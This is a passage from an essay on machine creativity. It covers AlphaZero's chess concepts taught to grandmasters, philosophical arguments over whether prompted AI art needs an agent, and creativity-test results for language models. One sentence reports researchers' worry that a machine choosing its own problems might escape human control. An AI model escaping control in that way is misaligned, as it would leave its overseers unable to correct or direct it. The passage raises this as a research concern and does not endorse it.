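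In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach a machine's ideas to people directly. They used AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess only by playing against itself, and looked for patterns in its network's internal activity that corresponded to particular plans. They kept a pattern only if it passed two tests: examples of it had to help another network choose better moves, and it had to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games. The first test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates.

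They then turned the surviving concepts into chess puzzles for four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each player first solved a set of puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's calculations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The results, with the players kept anonymous, were:

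| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but each had only 12 or 16 puzzles in a round, so the percentages represent gains of just five, three, two and one puzzles. No comparison group practised without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, and the puzzles in the last round may have been easier. The players' comments are perhaps more informative. In one position AlphaZero prepared to push a pawn on the side where its own king stood. A grandmaster called this "not natural" but could explain what the preparatory move was for. Schut and colleagues think that the concepts often combine familiar chess ideas in ways that go against the usual principles. If they are right, AlphaZero had found something more general than a list of good moves, and humans could understand at least some of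 it.

These are still ideas about board games. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, expects AI to take over much of AI research even if it stays relatively uncreative. But in *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, he observed that no more impressive machine insight had replaced move 37 in ten years, and called this "another weakly bearish signal". The signal may be weaker than he thinks, because move 37 owes some of its fame to a huge live audience and a human champion as the opponent. AI systems have also produced mathematical results since he wrote, which bear on whether his observation still holds.

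## A picture made from a prompt: does creativity need an agent?

Lee Sedol called AlphaGo creative because of a move he had not expected from a machine. Some philosophers would disagree, because they think that something new and valuable is creative only if somebody meant to make it, and that AlphaGo had no intentions.

*Computer creativity is a matter of agency* (Stokes and Paul, 2021) introduces this view by describing an up-and-coming artist who makes pictures for curious fans. One fan asked for "a calm still life in ethereal blue", and others wanted a Studio Ghibli landscape or a painting of humanity surviving artificial intelligence "by Greg Rutkowski", a real illustrator. The pictures are striking, and most people would at first take them for creative work. Stokes and Paul then reveal that the artist is a computer program. It uses CLIP, a neural network that learned from captioned pictures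 to score how well an image fits a piece of text. Roughly, a program like this starts from noise and keeps changing the image to raise the score.

Stokes and Paul expect readers to keep admiring the pictures and to credit the programmers, and perhaps the fans, but to hesitate to call the program creative. They think this hesitation is justified. In the abstract of their article, published by the Institute of Arts and Ideas in 2021, they write that creativity requires agents who are responsible for what they make, and that it is "not at all clear" that these programs are agents.

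### Who made the picture?

The person who wrote the prompt has an obvious claim to be the artist. *The Work of Art in the Age of Automated Production* describes the traditional idea of an artist as someone who has a vision, plans how to realise it and carries out the plan. A person who writes a prompt has some of the vision but leaves the execution, and most of the planning, to the program. Still, many people spend a lot of time refining their prompts, and many even try to keep them secret. In *Art-ificial*, the philosopher Alice Helliwell (2022) distinguishes five levels of autonomy in AI art. At the lowest, photo-editing software selects an object for its user. At the highest, a system decides for itself to make art, which no system did when she was writing. Prompted pictures are probably near her fourth level, where people set up the program but most of the process happens inside it.

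*Creativity Reconsidered*, a preprint by Pearson, Dennis and Cheong (2026), argues that neither the prompters nor the programmers can be the creators, because neither can foresee the result. Some image generators even have a language model rewrite the user's request first. But lack of foresight doesn't settle the matter, because an editor who commissions a magazine cover can't foresee the result either, and she may deserve credit for a good idea, though not for drawing it.

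Rutkowski developed the style that the program imitated, but he didn't choose what the picture would show. Similarly, if someone paints a new scene in Rembrandt's style, the painting isn't Rembrandt's.

That leaves the program, or nobody. The philosopher Lindsay Brainard describes the same difficulty with a poem in *The Curious Case of Uncurious Creation* (2025). In May 2023 she asked ChatGPT for a sonnet about cheese and got a funny one. She considers the engineers, the people whose feedback helped train the model, the people who wrote the text it learned from, and herself, and concludes that none of them seems responsible for the sonnet. She doesn't think ChatGPT is responsible either. Things can be valued without having an author, as pearls are, though it may sound odd to say that a decent poem has none.

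### The argument from agency

Helliwell (2025), in *Creativity, Agency, and AI*, sets out the case against the program before criticising it. In steps, it runs:

1. Creativity requires agency, which is the capacity for intentional action.
2. Intentional action requires mental states, such as beliefs and desires.
3. Current AI has no mental states.
4. So current AI is not creative.

Most of the dispute is about step 1. Berys Gaut supports it with the case of someone who knocks over paints in a studio, and the spill happens to make a beautiful and original picture on a canvas. The person who knocked them over was lucky, not creative. Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, argue more generally that nothing is creative unless it came about by the right kind of process. Pearson and colleagues report that Paul and Stokes think it would be nonsense to call a sunset creative. Paul and Stokes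 also argue that "creative" is a word of praise, and that people don't deserve praise for things they aren't responsible for.

The spilled paint example shows that accidents aren't creative, but Gaut needs to show more than that. Something can be no accident even though nobody intended it. Brainard, who accepts the agency condition, gives the example of her houseplants, which grow toward the window neither by accident nor by intention. The blue still life seems similar, since it was no accident that the program made something calm and blue when a fan asked for it.

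Helliwell therefore argues that the reasons for requiring agency do not justify requiring intentional action. It would be enough for a system to have a minimal, "teleological" kind of agency, meaning roughly that it works toward a goal. On this view, however, a tree that develops an elegant and distinctive canopy as it grows toward the light might count as creative, which Gaut wanted to rule out.

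The argument from praise is harder to answer, but it depends on what people are praising. "How creative of you" credits a person, while "What a creative solution" may praise only the solution, since someone could say it without knowing where the solution came from. Pearson and colleagues suggest that people who call a program creative are expressing approval without implying that the program deserves anything.

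Another reply is that human artists often have no clear idea of what they are making and cannot explain afterward how they did it. Margaret Boden and the philosopher Peter Langland-Hassan both make this point. It shows that an artist needn't intend the details of a work, but a songwriter who is surprised by a melody usually did intend to write a song. The program lacked even a general intention like that, unless working toward a goal counts as one. On step 3, Pearson and colleagues know of nobody who has argued at length that today's AI is conscious.

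### Does it have to be curious?

Brainard thinks creators are responsible for their work in a richer sense than having caused it, and she draws on two accounts of this responsibility. Gary Watson holds that an action belongs to someone in this sense if it shows what that person stands for. The sonnet praises cheese, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT likes cheese. Susan Wolf's stricter account requires makers to see in their work what we see in it. Wolf thinks it would be a mistake to judge El Greco by how elongated his figures were if an eye defect had made him insensitive to it.

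Brainard adds her own condition, that creativity requires curiosity, a motivation to gain knowledge, understanding or something similar. She imagines two carpenters who each build a beautiful dollhouse. One follows a plan from a library book and wants only to finish the commission. The other improvises, partly because she wants to see what she can make. Only the second is creative, and Brainard thinks curiosity is part of the reason. She says that ChatGPT pursues nothing unless someone tells it to, and that it doesn't care whether it learns anything.

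This example doesn't isolate curiosity, because the carpenter who lacks it also follows a plan. A third carpenter might have no plan and no interest in dollhouses, but invent a clever new joint because she wants to get paid and go home. She would seem creative. Brainard could reply that she was at least curious about how to solve her problem. But then curiosity means little more than looking for a solution, and it is less obvious that a program can't do that.

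Brainard also cites ChatGPT's statement that it has no preferences. This is weak evidence, since developers train how chatbots talk about themselves.

Brainard limits her claims to the language models that were publicly available in the summer of 2023, and one of her reasons is now out of date. She relied on a finding that GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, had no "inner dialogue" in which to work through a problem and criticise its own answers. *On the Creativity of AI Agents* (Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) describes AI agents (language models that work through many steps and use tools) that produce an answer, evaluate it and try again if it isn't good enough. They have something like the self-criticism that Brainard said was missing, although this doesn't show that they care about the answer.

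### Flair, skill and rules

Gaut requires a creative process to have what he calls "flair". He doesn't mean style. Flair has four parts, and each is there to exclude a particular kind of case:

| What flair requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|
| A relevant purpose | Knocking over paint that happens to make a good picture |
| Some understanding or skill | Mechanically trying every combination |
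| Judgment in applying any rules | Painting by numbers |
| An ability to evaluate the work | A chimpanzee that goes on painting until its trainer takes the picture away |

Gaut thinks AI isn't creative because it lacks understanding. Helliwell (2026), in *Can AI Create with flair?*, replies that Gaut sometimes asks for understanding *or* skill, and that AI can have skill. Gaut describes a skill as an accomplishment that not everyone has and that one can practise and learn, so making music is a skill but breathing isn't. An image generator learns from examples, some networks improve by repeatedly judging their own attempts, and most programs can't make good pictures.

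Her argument is weakest on accomplishment. She says we may call a system accomplished if we can attribute responsibility for the work to it. But the agency condition already raised the question of whether a program can be responsible for anything, so she cannot assume the answer here. She could drop accomplishment from the list, and skill would then be closer to plain reliability.

Helliwell's argument about mechanical search is stronger. Gaut called the chess computer Deep Blue "the epitome of an uncreative way to play chess", because it examined a vast number of positions and picked the best. Helliwell doubts that this objection applies to AlphaGo, because its networks select promising moves and evaluate positions. She adds that the newer image generators don't rely on mechanical search.

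A more traditional objection is that computers only follow rules. In *Rule-Bound Creativity and the Art of Artificial Intelligence*, Thomson-Jones (2026) rejects the simple version because artists have always done creative work under rules. Georges Perec, for instance, wrote a novel without the letter e. But Thomson-Jones argues that rule-bound work is creative only when an agent does it, and that the rules of generative AI can model some functions of agency without producing an agent.

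A model of a thing is often not the thing itself. A simulated storm doesn't get anyone wet, though a simulated calculator does add. Whether a model of an agent is itself an agent depends on what agency is. If agency requires conscious desires, modelling what agents do may never produce it. But if it only requires working toward a goal and adjusting to obstacles, a good enough model would be an agent.

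### An ability rather than an intention

Pearson and colleagues want to drop the agency condition but still exclude accidents. They start from a suggestion by Langland-Hassan, who compares a trained network to a guitar tuned to an open chord. When someone strums it, the strings harmonise, and this is no accident even if the player intended nothing in particular. Pearson and colleagues think tuning is not enough, because a machine might make one good picture and then break, or make the same picture forever. They say a creative system must have an *ability*, meaning that it must be organised so that it could produce new and valuable things again, in a way that isn't random.

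Nobody can observe such an ability directly, so people infer it from signs: a system succeeds repeatedly, adapts to obstacles, or was designed for the task. Stated intentions are another sign, which is why they seem so important when we judge people. On this view, though, they are evidence of creativity and not a requirement for it. Emily Brontë published only one novel, but everything known about how she planned and wrote it suggests that she could have written another.

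This handles both the spilled paint and the prompted pictures well. The person who knocked over the paint couldn't do it again, and the program can make another still life. But Pearson and colleagues' argument that the agency condition conflicts with how people talk is less convincing. They found that the phrase "creative AI" had become much more common in books and news articles in the years up to 2022, but they admit that some of those writers may have been denying that AI is creative. The phrase can also mean AI for creative work, much as "creative software" does. Even if most people called AI creative, Stokes and Paul could reply that they were wrong. Pearson and colleagues also cite a survey by Caterina Moruzzi, which found that people rated artificial agents lower than humans on both agency and creativity, and that the two ratings tended to go together. Both sides can explain this,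 because the ratings would go together whether agency is a requirement for creativity or just a sign of it.

Franceschelli and Musolesi avoid having to choose by separating two kinds of creativity. "Functionalist" creativity depends on whether the output is new, surprising and valuable. "Ontological" creativity also depends on the process, the maker and the maker's place in a society. They credit AI agents with the first kind, up to a point, and cite the language model GPT-5.2, which found a new formula in theoretical physics by spotting a pattern in simpler expressions. They deny that agents have the second kind, because agents have no interest of their own in a task, do not intend anything, and do not learn permanently from experience. An agent may look up what happened yesterday, but its language model does not change.

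The lack of lasting learning after training may matter less for a singularity than for an artist's career. In recursive self-improvement, what one system discovers can be used to train the next.

They also doubt that current agents can reach transformational creativity, because a language model chooses its actions from a probability model of human language. AlphaGo is a reason for caution here. Its first guesses also came from a model of human behaviour, yet search led it to a move that people would almost never play. But AlphaGo stayed within the rules of Go, so it does not refute the argument.

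### Kelly's argument from accepted standards

In *A philosopher argues that an AI can't be an artist* (MIT Technology Review, 2019), the philosopher Sean Kelly argues against the singularity. He criticises the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who both expect a burst of progress once machines reach human-level intelligence. Kelly thinks they treat superhuman achievement as ordinary human achievement done faster. In his view, the highest creativity is a different kind of achievement, so speed will not produce it.

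Kelly thinks an innovation is creative only if some community eventually accepts it as good. A concert that Schoenberg conducted in Vienna in 1913 ended in a riot, but he went on to change what people understood music to be. Kelly admits that a program could alter its own rules of composition and write music just as strange. But people also found in Schoenberg's work a vision of what the world should be. Kelly thinks we cannot interpret music that way once we know an algorithm produced it, because algorithms are not moral agents. On this view, a machine can meet a standard we already have, such as sounding like Bach, but cannot change our standards.

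He calls Go a "toy domain" because nobody can dispute that a good strategy is one that wins. He then considers a machine that proves an important theorem. If mathematicians can understand the proof, he argues, the machine may deserve to be called creative, but it has not massively surpassed us. If even the best of them cannot understand it, it doesn't count as a proof, because proving something means proving it to someone.

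Kelly concedes that his conclusion depends partly on social norms. People might one day attribute creativity to machines, but he says this would be because we had "denigrated ourselves". So his claim is at least partly about how we ought to regard machines, rather than about the limits of what they can make.

In the first half of his dilemma, he also overlooks the difference between following an idea and finding it. Many students can follow a proof they could never have thought of. If a machine produced a thousand important proofs in a week, and mathematicians understood each of them afterward, the machine would still have far surpassed them.

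In engineering, the second half fails too. A bridge stands whether or not anyone understands why or sees a vision of the good in it. Brainard discusses AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins from the sequences of their building blocks, with atomic accuracy even when no similar structure is known. Scientists cannot fully say how it arrives at its predictions. The science writer Philip Ball has complained that it evades the problem of how proteins fold instead of solving it, and Brainard agrees that scientists also want explanations. But researchers can use a correct prediction to develop a drug without having the explanation. Likewise, a training method that nobody understood could still produce a more capable AI system.

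Kelly replies that engineering has objective tests, but that they apply only once somebody has specified the problem fairly well. He denies that the development of new technologies has an objective measure of success. This has some force for AI research, where people disagree about what would make one system better than another, and a high exam score may not be what anybody wanted. But a self-improving process needs only a standard it can work with. If each generation of machines were much better than the last at designing AI, the effects would be enormous even if critics thought the machines had the wrong idea of intelligence.

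Kelly's best example is Einstein. Other physicists, including Hendrik Lorentz and Henri Poincaré, had already written down the equations of special relativity. Kelly says Einstein gets the credit because he understood what the equations meant and could convince others. That understanding also led him to general relativity ten years later. A machine that could write down useful equations without understanding them might miss the discoveries they lead to.

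### Two meanings in Marks's argument

Marks's argument against a singularity works only if both of its premises use "creative" in the same sense. The argument has problems whether or not that sense includes agency.

If a creative thing must come from a responsible agent, as Stokes and Paul hold, then computers may well not be creative, but Marks gives no reason to think that better AI requires that sort of creativity. If being creative only means producing new and valuable designs, then better AI plausibly requires creativity, but the arguments about agency don't show that computers lack it. Brainard denies that current AI is creative but also says that it "can create".

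Marks could avoid this problem by talking only about what machines produce. His argument would then depend entirely on evidence that machines cannot come up with the inventions that AI research needs.

A defender of Marks could better argue that agency affects what gets invented. Franceschelli and Musolesi cite psychological research in which people who found a task interesting in itself came up with more creative solutions. They also cite work suggesting that people are more creative with problems they discover than with problems others give them. They report that language models still produce their most original outputs from careful and original prompts. If machines always need a person to think of the next good question, they will not improve themselves for long without people.

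The research on motivation may not carry over to machines. Bored people stop trying, but a program keeps going as long as someone runs it. A machine also may not need a person to give it a new aim at every step. Someone could give it one goal, building a better AI system, and let it choose which smaller problems to solve, although it might choose badly.

Curiosity also makes people notice things they were not looking for, and a lack of it may be a more serious handicap here. A researcher may get a strange result that doesn't help with her task, and spend a year on it because she wants to know what happened. A program built only to maximize its score will discard the same result. Engineers can partly make up for this by rewarding a program for exploring unfamiliar possibilities as well as for succeeding. Franceschelli and Musolesi call this an approximation of real interest in a task. They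 are wary of building machines with real interest, because a machine that chose its own problems might pick useless ones or escape human control. Developers who share that worry may prefer to keep choosing the problems themselves.

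## Creativity tests taken by people and by language models

Researchers can give programs the same creativity tests that psychologists give to people. Most of these tests measure divergent thinking, which means producing varied answers to a question with no single right answer.

The Alternative Uses Task asks for unusual uses of an ordinary object. Building a house is an obvious use for a brick, and a paperweight is a slightly less obvious one. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a version in which 170 people reported only their most original idea for each object. For "kite", one person suggested paper to write on. Four raters scored every idea from 1 to 5. Other versions ask for as many ideas as possible, and raters may also consider how many there are and whether they would work. *The Role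 of Semantic Associations as a Metacognitive Cue* cites several studies in which people who did well on the task tended to have achieved more in the arts and sciences.

Rating ideas by hand is slow, and raters disagree. The Divergent Association Task does without them. It asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible, and a computer scores the list using word embeddings. An embedding represents a word as a long list of numbers, worked out from the words that tend to appear near it in a huge amount of text. One can think of each list as an arrow. The arrows for "cat" and "dog" point in similar directions, because people use the two words in similar contexts. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles, so the score is

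score = 100 × the average of (1 − cosine) over all pairs of words

The standard version uses the first seven valid words, which make 21 pairs. Scores could in theory run from 0 to 200, but most fall between 50 and 100.

In a three-word example with invented cosines, suppose someone writes "shoe", "sock" and "volcano". Shoe and sock have a cosine of 0.6, shoe and volcano 0.1, and sock and volcano 0.05. The three distances are 40, 90 and 95, for a score of 75. If the person replaces "sock" with "treaty", which has a cosine of 0.05 with "shoe" and 0 with "volcano", the distances become 95, 90 and 100, and the score rises to 95.

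### Average people and the most creative people

Studies using the Alternative Uses Task have disagreed about whether people or models do better, partly because they scored the answers differently. *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024) found GPT-4 more original than 151 people, even after allowing for the number of ideas. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026), a review of research up to June 2026, concludes that models beat the average person on divergent thinking in most independent comparisons, by roughly 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. The review attributes some of this advantage to models producing more ideas.

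The largest comparisons use the Divergent Association Task, because a computer can score any number of word lists. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, compared 500 lists from each model with those of 100,000 people from English-speaking countries, divided equally between men and women and among five age groups. GPT-4 beat the human average, and Google's GeminiPro roughly matched it. They then added more models, released up to June 2025. Several scored above the average person, but none reached the average of the top half of people.

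This comparison favors people more than it appears to. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues chose the top tenth of people by their scores on this same test, so the group includes some who were just lucky that day. They then compared this group with each model's average list. It would be fairer to retest those people or to use the top tenth of each model's lists.

Another large study suggests that some gap between the best people and the best models would remain. Shen and Uzzi (2026), in *Human versus Machine Creativity*, compared about 10,000 people on four continents with 200,000 model responses. According to *Beating the Bot* (2026), an article in the University of Hong Kong's HKU Bulletin, people's lists and models' lists both averaged about 79, but people's scores ranged from around 35 to 95, while the models' scores stayed between about 70 and 85.

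Making models bigger may not close the gap. In *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026) gave the test 700 times to each of 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and compared the results with those of 26,585 people, who averaged 80.86. The models had between 14 million and 2.4 trillion parameters, or adjustable settings. Larger models scored higher, but each increase in size brought a smaller gain. The fitted curve peaks at roughly 100 billion parameters and is about three points lower at a trillion. That drop means little, because Zhuo and colleagues fitted a parabola, which has to turn down somewhere, and had to guess the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models. The flattening is more believable, since it remained when they left those models out. They found the same pattern when they asked the models to write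 plot summaries for 250 films.

### Why a high score may mislead

In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) gave the Divergent Association Task to 15 models, including GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared their scores with those of a program that draws nouns at random from WordNet, a large database of English words. None of the models beat the program. The comparison slightly favored the program, which could use technical terms that the models were told to avoid. Even so, a process that involves no thought should not get top marks on a test of creativity.

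The test has this problem because it measures only novelty, which is one half of the standard definition of creativity. Random nouns are far apart in meaning but useless. Beaty and Johnson (2021), in *Automating creativity assessment with SemDis*, report a study of word associations in which distance correlated almost perfectly with people's ratings of novelty but only moderately with their ratings of creativity. This limitation may matter less when people take the test, because they need some mental flexibility to get away from obvious associations, while a program can skip that step.

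Nakajima and colleagues' own test adds a cue word. The ten nouns must still differ from each other, but each must also relate to the cue. For "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash's list included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". A model qualifies only if its words are, on average, closer to the cue than random words are. The test then ranks qualifying models by how far apart their words are.

On this test, smaller and faster models generally scored higher than larger, more advanced ones, which stayed closer to the cue. This doesn't show that the small models are more creative. Every model qualified at every setting, so the final ranking depended only on distance, and a model could do well with barely relevant answers. The human benchmark is also too limited to establish the right balance between distance and relevance, since it consists of 99 lists from 11 people, most of them native Dutch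 speakers.

The ranking of the models also depends on the choice of embedding. Three of the four embeddings that Nakajima and colleagues tried ranked the models in much the same order, but the fourth gave an order with no significant relation to the others.

Instructions also change the result. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues found that GPT-4 scored higher when they told it to vary the origins of its words, and lower when they told it to use opposites, since opposites such as "light" and "darkness" are close in meaning. Nakajima and colleagues told models to maximise their score on the Divergent Association Task, without saying how the test works. Most of the models then did better than with the ordinary instructions. This suggests that their training data included descriptions of the test, and it may have included good answers too. Companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders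 can't check.

The way a model picks its words can matter as much. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, reported that GPT-4 beat 96 percent of people when it always chose the likeliest next word. That method produces essentially one list, which is weak evidence of the model's usual performance. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues varied how randomly GPT-4 chose its words, its best average score over 500 lists was 85.6, which beat 72 percent of people.

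It is also unclear how much any one test says about others. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CreativityPrism*, gave 17 models eight tasks in three areas. The divergent thinking tasks include the two tests above. In the writing tasks, models write short stories. In the logical tasks, they solve programming problems without the usual techniques, or find a solution to a mathematical problem that differs from the known ones. Other language models did much of the scoring, after Hou and colleagues had checked their judgments against those of human raters. These are some of the scores, where 1 is the maximum:

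| Model | Divergent thinking | Creative writing | Logical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.679 | 0.316 | 0.320 |
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.614 | 0.269 | 0.529 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.736 | 0.385 | 0.554 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.722 | 0.518 | 0.682 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.768 | 0.571 | 0.726 |

Mistral-7B, a small model that can run on an ordinary computer, nearly matches GPT-4.1 at divergent thinking but scores less than half as high in logical reasoning. These models are all old now, and newer ones would probably do much better on the logical tasks, but the finding that a model can be good at one kind of task and poor at another will probably last. Models that scored well on one measure of novelty often did badly on another, and some of the measures were negatively correlated. Hou and colleagues explain this by noting that novelty is always relative to something. An unusual use for a bottle is new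 compared with what people commonly say, whereas a new proof has to differ from known proofs and also be correct.

### Thousands of similar answers

Language models repeat words across lists more than people do, which can make a list look original only when it is read alone. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' study, 70 percent of GPT-4's lists contained the word "microscope" and 60 percent contained "elephant". More than 90 percent of the lists from GPT-4-turbo, a later version, included "ocean". People's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4 percent of their lists. Shen and Uzzi's study also found more repetition among models. In random draws of 1,000 words, the human answers contained 577 different words on average and the models' answers contained 181.

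The average score does not measure how much a model's lists vary, because a model that wrote the same excellent list every time would still have a high average.

Comparing 500 answers from one model with answers from 500 people is a little misleading. The model starts each conversation with no memory of the others, so it is more like one person answering 500 times and forgetting each attempt. That person would probably repeat a few favorite words too. Similar answers from models built by different companies are more surprising.

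*Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, looked for repetitiveness in models' answers, using a collection of 26,000 open-ended questions of the kind people ask chatbots. In one example, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The answers fell into two main groups, a larger one that called time a river and a smaller one that called it a weaver. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave several creativity tests to people and to a broad range of models, and Neuroscience News reports that they found the same repetitiveness in Gemini, GPT and Llama models. One likely cause is that companies train their models on much the same text. Another is that the companies then train the models to give answers people like, which favors safe choices.

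Sameness matters for a singularity because one reason to expect fast progress from AI systems that do research is that a company could run thousands of them at once. If a thousand copies all propose the same experiment, they are not much better than one at producing ideas, though they could still divide up the work of testing them. One way to reduce the problem is to have a program record the ideas already tried, show them to the model and ask for something else. But if every model tends toward the same small set of ideas, asking for more may only produce worse ones.

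### Where the novelty comes from

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability, based on patterns it learned in training, and the program running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A new sentence can therefore come about either because the learned patterns combine in a way that no one has written before or because the random choice lands on an unlikely token.

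A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. At temperature T, the program raises each probability p to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model gives "river" a probability of 0.7, "thief" 0.2 and "tailor" 0.1 as the next word in a metaphor about time:

| Temperature | river | thief | tailor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
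| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

A higher temperature makes "tailor" more likely without improving the basis for choosing it. The ranking of words by probability is the same at every temperature, and words with a very low probability also become more likely.

The experiments only partly support this. When Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues raised GPT-4's temperature from 0.5 to 1.5, it scored higher and repeated itself less. But in Nakajima and colleagues' tests of 15 models, a higher temperature helped some and hurt others. On the test with cue words, the answers from several of the larger models, such as Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, hardly became more varied. Nakajima and colleagues suspect that training models to be helpful and safe has narrowed what they will say, but acknowledge that their data can't prove it. Raising the temperature also has a drawback, since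 at the highest setting 68 of GPT-4's 539 answers to the cue words were invalid.

Vaishnavh Nagarajan and colleagues argue in *Roll the Dice & Look Before You Leap* (2025) that training itself limits models' creativity. In the usual training, a model sees the beginning of a real text and predicts the next token, then sees the correct token and predicts the one after that. This never requires the model to plan ahead, but some creative work does. Someone inventing a pun, for example, has to think of the word with two meanings before writing the sentence that leads up to it.

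Nagarajan and colleagues tested language models on small artificial tasks. In one, a model learns from examples that each list two siblings followed by their parent, and then has to produce new sibling pairs. To do this well, it should first choose a parent and then two of that parent's children. But because the parent comes last in the training examples, the model can learn to look it up from the siblings it has already seen. That shortcut teaches it little about how to choose the siblings. Other tasks asked for new patterns, such as a set of links that form a closed loop when put in the right order. The researchers counted how many outputs were valid, different from each other and absent from the training examples. Models trained to predict several tokens together did better than models trained in the usual way. Attaching a random string to the start of the input gave about as much variety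 as raising the temperature, and sometimes more.

The experiments used small models. Unlike them, today's leading systems usually write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They can name the parent in their notes and then list the siblings, so the order of the final answer matters less. Developers also reward models for correct whole answers, not only for predicting the next token. The result is therefore good evidence that plain next-token training is poor at teaching planned leaps, but much weaker evidence that current systems cannot make them.

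Reasoning in writing before answering doesn't always make a model's answers more novel. In *CreativityPrism*, DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 0.575 for novelty, while DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company that answers more directly, scored 0.616. The difference is small and comes from a single run. It may also be due to the choice of tasks, since long reasoning probably helps less with naming unrelated nouns than with designing an experiment.

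### From word lists to inventions

Psychologists use these tests because people's scores correlate to some degree with real creative achievement, but the same may not be true of machines. A person who can multiply six-digit numbers in their head is probably good at mathematics, but a calculator that does the same has no mathematical talent. People who are good at making remote associations tend to have other abilities that science needs, such as noticing when an idea is wrong. A language model can be good at remote associations without having those other abilities, as Mistral-7B seems to be.

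Both optimists and skeptics therefore read too much into the results. HKU Bulletin reports that the Hong Kong researchers think AI cannot yet create new knowledge. They may have other grounds for this, but comparing word lists can't show it. Beating the average person at naming nouns doesn't show that a model can invent things, either. Hou and colleagues left scientific discovery out of their tests because there was no reliable automatic way to score it. The closest substitute is to have experts rate research ideas, but a highly rated idea may still fail when someone tries it.

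The tests count against one version of the claim that machines cannot be creative. If combinational creativity, in Boden's sense, is enough, then language models have about as much of it as an ordinary person. But random nouns score even higher, which supports her view that the hard part is telling which combinations are good. Neither the Divergent Association Task nor the version with cue words requires a model to do that.

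## Natural selection: invention without an inventor

Most biologists think that natural selection produced human intelligence without having any intelligence of its own. If they are right, a process can produce something far more intelligent than itself without being creative, at least in the sense of having ideas.

The process needs variation, inheritance and selection. Members of a population differ, partly because of mutations, which are copying errors in DNA. Offspring tend to resemble their parents, and some inherited differences affect how many offspring an animal leaves. Suppose one mouse in 10,000 has a mutation that gives it 1 percent more surviving offspring. The ratio of mice with the mutation to mice without it then grows by 1 percent per generation, and after about 930 generations half the population has it. This calculation ignores luck, which eliminates most new mutations while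 they are rare. Later useful mutations can build on the first. Mutations occur whether or not they would be useful, and no step requires foresight.

The argument against the necessity premise is short:

1. Natural selection has no ideas and no foresight.
2. Natural selection produced human intelligence.
3. So a process can produce intelligence without having ideas.

If this argument is sound, the strict reading of the premise, that AI can't improve itself at all without creativity, is much less plausible.

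Chalmers uses evolution for a slightly different purpose, to argue that people will eventually build AI. He reasons that if a process without forethought could produce human-level intelligence, engineers with forethought should be able to do it much faster. He considers several objections, such as that evolution had supernatural help or enormous luck. He suggests saying that evolution produced intelligence "mechanically and nonmiraculously", to make clear what a critic has to deny.

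Chalmers's argument relies on the engineers' intelligence, so Marks could reply that people would be supplying the creativity. In a more relevant footnote to the same paper, Chalmers says that evolution might count as an indirect example of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones, but he sets it aside because he has a more direct kind of creation in mind.

### The no-free-lunch objection

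Marks doubts that blind search can do this sort of work. In his Mind Matters article, he says only that some computer scientists were giving up on using evolutionary programs to get AI to write better AI. Others have since combined evolutionary search with language models. Ten years before the article, Marks had made a deeper objection with William Dembski, a leading defender of intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of an intelligent designer's work.

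Dembski and Marks (2009), in *Conservation of Information in Search*, argue that a search does better than chance only if it uses information about the problem. One of their examples is a lock with five wheels, each numbered from 0 to 9. There are 100,000 combinations, so someone who tries eight of them has a probability *p* of 0.00008 of opening it. If she knows that every digit is even, only 3,125 combinations remain, and her probability *q* rises to 0.00256. They measure the value of this tip in bits:

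active information = log₂(*q* / *p*)

Here *q* is 32 times *p*, so the tip is worth 5 bits. A false tip would be worse than none, because she would try only combinations that can't work. Dembski and Marks say that when a computer search succeeds at a hard problem, the programmer has supplied this kind of information, even if it is so familiar that nobody notices it.

They support this with the "no free lunch" theorem for search, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. The theorem shows that all search methods that never test the same candidate twice do equally well when averaged over every possible way of scoring the candidates.

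For example, suppose three designs, A, B and C, each either work or don't, which makes eight possible cases, all equally likely. If someone tests A and finds that it works, four cases remain. B works in two of them, and so does C, so the result for A doesn't help in deciding what to test next, even if B is almost identical to A.

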